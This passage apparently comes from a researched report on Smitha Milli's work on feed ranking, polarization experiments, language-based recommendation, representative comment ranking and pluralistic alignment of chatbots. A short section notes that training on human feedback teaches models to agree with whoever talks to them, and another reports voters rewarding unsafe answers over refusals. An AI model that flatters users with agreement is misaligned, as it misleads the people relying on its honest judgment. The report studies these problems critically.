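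### Choosing weights for noisy signals

Because few people answer surveys or press "Show less", platforms still rank mostly by weighted sums of predicted behaviours. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out how to set those weights in a model with one user and two producers competing for the top spot. They describe each behaviour by its value-faithfulness (how much more often users do it with content they value), its noisiness (how uncertain the prediction is) and its strategy-robustness (how hard it is for producers to manipulate). For the user, the best weight is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. If a like has value-faithfulness 0.6 and variance 2, and a click has 0.3 and 0.5, the click should get twice the weight of the like, despite its lower value-faithfulness. Strategy-robustness makes no difference to the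 user in this model, because both producers put equal effort into manipulating the ranking and the effects cancel out. It does matter to the producers, because that effort is wasted.

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on data about some 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the sign of true value and found that their weights put more valued links at the top than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula was not designed for either. The result depends on the assumption about "love", which plays the same part as the anchor variable in the earlier Twitter model. The test also did not show how publishers would respond to the new weights.

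### From passing reactions to lasting attitudes

The audit recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet, and such feelings may fade. The audit could also understate the algorithm's influence. Writers learn to produce what the algorithm rewards, and users tend to follow accounts it has shown them, so the algorithm would also affect the chronological timeline that served as the baseline.

A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, published in 2023, had already found no such effect. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not detectably change affective polarization, which is how much more partisans dislike the other side than their own. Milli and colleagues replied that such an experiment can't detect changes in what people write, because everyone outside the experiment still posts for the old algorithm.

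Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offered another explanation. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. People who tried the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and afterwards the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. So an experiment that only switches the algorithm off can miss the influence it has already had. The comparison is imperfect because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't.

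This helps explain why the Facebook experiment found no change in political opinions, but it gives less support to the idea that the algorithm polarizes users. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on the same platform only a few months after Milli's audit and found no effect on affective polarization in either direction, even when they switched the algorithm on. The worse feelings that Milli's participants reported after individual tweets apparently do not build up into a measurable dislike of the other party, at least within seven weeks.

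Moving specific posts up or down has had more effect than switching whole algorithms. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to raise or lower posts with partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. This shifted feelings about the other party by about two points on a "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth from 0 to 100. This result may be compatible with the weaker effect of switching algorithms. Twitter's algorithm added only about three hostile posts per hundred in Milli's audit, and switching feeds also changes how much news and entertainment people see, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile posts.

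### Five rankings over six months

The longest of these experiments is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Its lead author, Jonathan Stray, works at CHAI, and both Milli and Hadfield-Menell are among the 44 authors. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition:

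- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take positions people don't expect of them.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.
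- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

Together, the five alternative rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on the thermometer, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the US, so the change offsets about two and a half years of growth, but it is tiny by any other standard. The combined effect was statistically significant (p < 0.05), which is fairly weak support in a study with ten main outcomes, although all five rankings lowered polarization. Only Add News and the ranking that also moved down toxic posts had significant effects individually.

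The alternatives reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The increase on X suggests that its current ranking isn't the best for keeping people there, which makes it more plausible that a platform would adopt an alternative. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04 SD), mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and may have displaced posts they valued.

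Adopting such a ranking could have a larger effect than the trial measured. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and a change for all users might also lead politicians and journalists to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect both factors to strengthen the effect, but the trial could not test either. It also did not test the timeline that Milli had simulated, because none of the five rankings was based on asking users which posts they wanted to see.

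## The work at Meta on user control and disagreement, 2024–2026

Milli's simulated timeline could reorder only about twenty tweets, and users had to rate each of them first. To rank by stated preferences in practice, a platform would have to choose among millions of posts that the user has never seen. Milli is a research scientist in FAIR's AI & Society group at Meta, where they have worked on a way for users to describe what they want in writing. They have also worked on what a system should show when its users disagree. In a talk at Yale, *Intentionally Curated, Collectively Constrained*, Milli (2025) presented both as alternatives to feeds that maximise engagement.

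### Requests in plain language

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a recommender that accepts requests such as "I want to see posts that are funny and witty but not mean". Milli is one of the two senior authors. For user u, item i and request r, the system computes

score = Σ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

The first term is the usual weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other signals. The second adds v, an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request. The weight w_control sets the balance between revealed and stated preferences.

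A large language model can judge whether an item fits a request, but asking it about every item is far too slow when a platform has billions of them. Carroll and colleagues had a language model make many such judgments in advance and trained cheaper models to imitate them:

1. One language model wrote requests that users of MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings, might plausibly make. They ranged from passing moods to standing rules and hopes for self-improvement.
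2. A second language model scored how well randomly chosen films matched each request, which produced 220,000 training examples.
3. The researchers trained two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One encodes the user and the request, and the other encodes the film. Multiplying the two lists together gives approximately the score that the language model would have given.
4. The system computes the lists for all films beforehand. When a request arrives, it computes one new list and multiplies it by the stored ones.

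Because the last step takes little computation, a request can affect which items the system retrieves from the whole catalogue. Earlier tools that used language models mostly reordered a shortlist the engagement algorithm had already chosen.

Adding the two scores worked poorly, so the researchers ranked the films once by engagement and once by fit to the request, then combined the ranks. In their user study, they set w_control, the weight on the request ranking, to 0.995. If the two weights sum to one, one place in the request ranking counts for about as much as 200 places in the engagement ranking. The study therefore tested something closer to a search engine with slight personalization than to an even balance between the two rankings.

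In a larger test, Carroll and colleagues paired MovieLens users at random and measured how closely one user's recommendations could be made to resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade alone closed most of the gap between the most dissimilar pairs. Adding written requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for dissimilar pairs and by about 30% for similar ones. A language model played the user, comparing the current list with the target and revising its request up to three times. Real users have no target list, and the extra attempts may account for some of the gain.

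The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests, in varying order. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without, their sense of control at 5.4 and 4.4, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that was not significant.

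The study had nineteen participants, enough to detect a three-point jump in how easily users can express themselves. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate drop in engagement, so it cannot support the researchers' conclusion that requests do not reduce engagement. The participants were also film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and they could tell which version was new. The larger uncertainty is whether people would keep writing requests after the first eight minutes. Carroll and colleagues note that users rarely touch the controls platforms already offer. A study of films also provides little evidence about the angry political posts that motivated the work.

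### Five slots and two camps

One participant asked for films that he and his partner would both enjoy, and another thought the tool would help her choose films for evenings with friends. In a comment section, the group is much larger, and its members may have little in common.

Some publishers rank comments with civility classifiers, and others use "bridging" rules, which favour comments that people on different sides approve of. Revel, Milli and colleagues worried in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) that both can hide legitimate views. Civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English, and a bridging rule may favour moderates. They imagined a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams where the only posts both sides support are about a player who has played for both.

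Their remedy is a constraint called justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues developed for electing committees. Suppose a platform picks k comments for n users, each of whom approves of some comments.

- A group of users is *cohesive* if there is at least one comment that all its members approve.
- A selection *represents* a group if at least one member approves at least one of the selected comments.
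- A selection of k comments satisfies *justified representation* if it represents every cohesive group of at least n/k users.

In an example with 100 readers and five comment slots, 60 readers approve every comment from one camp and no others, and the other 40 do the same for the opposing camp. Ranking by approvals can give the larger camp all five slots, because each of its comments has 60 approvals and each of the smaller camp's has 40. The threshold for representation is 100/5 = 20 readers. The 40 are a cohesive group above that threshold, so at least one of their comments must appear. Replacing one of the larger camp's comments with one of theirs reduces total approvals from 300 to 280.

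This is a weak guarantee, since a proportional split would give the smaller camp two slots. If its members agree less with one another, the rule may protect only some of them. For example, if just 21 of the 40 approve the selected comment, the other 19 are too few to claim a slot, even if they all approve some other comment. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement looks minimal and suggest stronger versions for future work. One advantage of the rule is that the platform doesn't need to know anyone's politics or ethnicity, because the approvals determine the groups.

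Revel and colleagues measure how much the rule lowers the score by dividing the best possible score by the best score achievable under the rule. They call this ratio the price of justified representation, and in the example it is 300/280, or 1.07. In the worst case it can be as high as k for a bridging score, and it has no upper limit for a classifier that uses only the text. But they proved that the ratio is much lower when users fall into a few camps and each camp has at least one comment that all its members approve. With g camps, g comments are enough to represent everybody, and the platform can fill the other k − g slots with its highest-scoring comments. The ratio is therefore at most k/(k − g). For two camps, that limit is 1.67 with five slots and 1.11 with twenty.

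They tested the rule on comments from Remesh, a service that governments and companies use to collect opinions. In two sessions of about 300 people each, participants had answered questions about campus protests and voted on one another's answers. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments, with and without the constraint:

| What the ranking maximises | People with no comment they approve, without the rule | With the rule | Average price |
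|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals ("engagement") | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier for qualities such as curiosity and respect | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

These prices mean losing roughly 5%, 6% and 15% of the score. The last figure overstates the loss that representation requires, because the classifier's own top eight comments already satisfied the rule for all ten questions, making the true price 1.00. The loss came from the researchers' fast approximation, which starts by picking representative comments without checking whether the top eight already satisfy the rule.

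The small drop in engagement is also less informative than it sounds, because "engagement" here means approvals rather than clicks or time spent. Participants had voted on only a small share of the comments, and Remesh's model predicted the rest of their votes. Nobody saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how people would respond to them. A social-media platform would probably have to infer approval from likes or upvotes. Milli had already encountered the problem with this at Twitter, where people sometimes favourite a tweet just to end a conversation.

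### Preferences that the answers can't reveal

In their work on language models, Milli returned to a kind of feedback from their early papers. Developers train chatbots partly on preference datasets, in which people choose the best of several answers to a prompt. Jeon, Milli and Dragan had modelled the same sort of comparison for robots, but the people choosing between chatbot answers may not all want the same thing.

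A model can serve such people in more than one way. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) draws on a distinction by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues between three modes of pluralistic alignment. An "Overton" model presents a range of reasonable answers, a "distributional" model reflects how views are spread across a population, and a "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective when asked. All three depend on learning how people's preferences differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of collecting preferences often makes this impossible.

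The researchers first surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday chatbot prompts, each with four answers, and chose the answer they liked best. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, so that one might be secular, another traditional and the third balanced. A second set of prompts contrasted self-expression with "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security. The researchers also had 21 language models write their own answers to the same prompts, and used another model to classify those answers.

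People's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every country. Almost all the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Models from different developers thus expressed much the same values, which Zhang and colleagues call an algorithmic monoculture. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The others were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. Each person's score averages only about seven choices per dimension, so the survey probably exaggerates the spread among people somewhat, but that noise would not explain why the models cluster in one corner. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way.

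The monoculture matters for training because people can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose several people tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, people's choices can't show who wanted which kind. A feature that is identical in every option drops out of the formula, as with the lava in inverse reward design, so adding more annotators won't help.

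Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one or more models. In 60–80% of cases, four such samples included no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. Zhang and colleagues instead told one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, since including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The average share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

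They then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using prompts from an existing dataset called PRISM. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, close to chance. With the new samples from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that the candidate answers limited what training could achieve. It doesn't show that real users would be happier with the outcome, because a language model both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results.

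Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28–90 an hour, depending on education and country. Each conversation ran for two to four turns. In the first turn, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Meta's Llama model. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and for 44% of them annotators explained their choice. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers need this overlap to apply voting rules like justified representation, which require many people's opinions of the same answers.

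### What people vote for

A dataset with varied answers may still teach a model something its developers didn't intend. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check for this before training. They turn the two answers in a comparison into lists of numbers and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features that represent recurring differences between answers. About four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant. The features predict people's choices better than chance, achieving about two thirds of the improvement of a conventional reward model.

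The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. The results support the argument for varied sampling, since answers in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values. But in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think this is because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Asking a model for diverse values may lead it to bring up values where nobody wanted them. A chatbot trained on the votes could then learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

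The most worrying result came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the strong examples the researchers examined, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, yet people overwhelmingly chose the other answer. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers who mix the two datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

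Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where this feature was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the right answer, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that they report as "+37%" in their abstract. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes did much worse than chance. The corrected model still got most of the safety questions wrong, and its performance on the other parts of the test did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained with this reward model would behave more safely.

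Reversing votes seems justified when people vote for answers that help with crimes, but it means researchers overrule the people whose preferences they collected. Milli and colleagues had taken a milder approach with the Twitter timeline, penalizing hostility only to break ties. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a different problem with LMArena, which ranks models by a single estimate of quality. If users disagree about what makes a good answer, the top few models may all suit the same group. The paper proposes a ranking that fairly represents large groups with shared preferences, as in the comment example.

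Movva and colleagues also explored adapting a model to individuals. Annotators in Community Alignment varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, and an estimated 18% did. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of that person's choices by about 1%. The gain is small, but the method lets developers personalise format without personalising politics, which could put users in echo chambers.

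*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls pluralistic alignment "necessary but incomplete" when it only aggregates preferences, because training on human feedback also teaches models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Even a model trained on varied preferences may therefore stop disagreeing with its users. A dataset of people's favourite answers is poorly suited to fixing this, since people may favour answers that agree with them.

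### Research inside an advertising company

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it benefits when people spend more time on its platforms. A critic could argue that it will support research on alternatives only as long as they leave engagement intact. The researchers do present compatibility with engagement as a selling point in the papers on CTRL-Rec and representative ranking. That may be sensible, because a platform is more likely to adopt a method that does little to reduce its revenue. But neither paper tests the hardest case, in which giving users what they ask for makes them spend less time on the site. CTRL-Rec also lets the platform set w_control, the weight on users' requests. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose such weights through A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. If platforms judge those tests by engagement, w_control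 could end up close to zero.

The objection applies less to the experiments in CTRL-Rec and *What's In My Human Feedback?*, because university researchers ran them and Meta had only an advisory role. Meta was much more closely involved in Community Alignment, whose authors include members of its governance and AI policy teams, but Meta released the data for others to check and use.

None of the four papers reports that Meta has put the methods into a product. Carroll and colleagues call their film recommender a proof of concept, and Revel and colleagues list questions to settle before deployment, such as whether to count every user's approval or only that of people who saw the post. Revel and colleagues also say that a related method, bridging-based ranking, has already been used for comments on Facebook and for choosing crowd-written fact checks on X.

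*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that language model developers could in principle preserve disagreement, but that the demand for consistent, scalable and usable products favours a single coherent style of response. On that view, even a company with data as varied as Community Alignment would average away the differences unless it had committed to keeping them.
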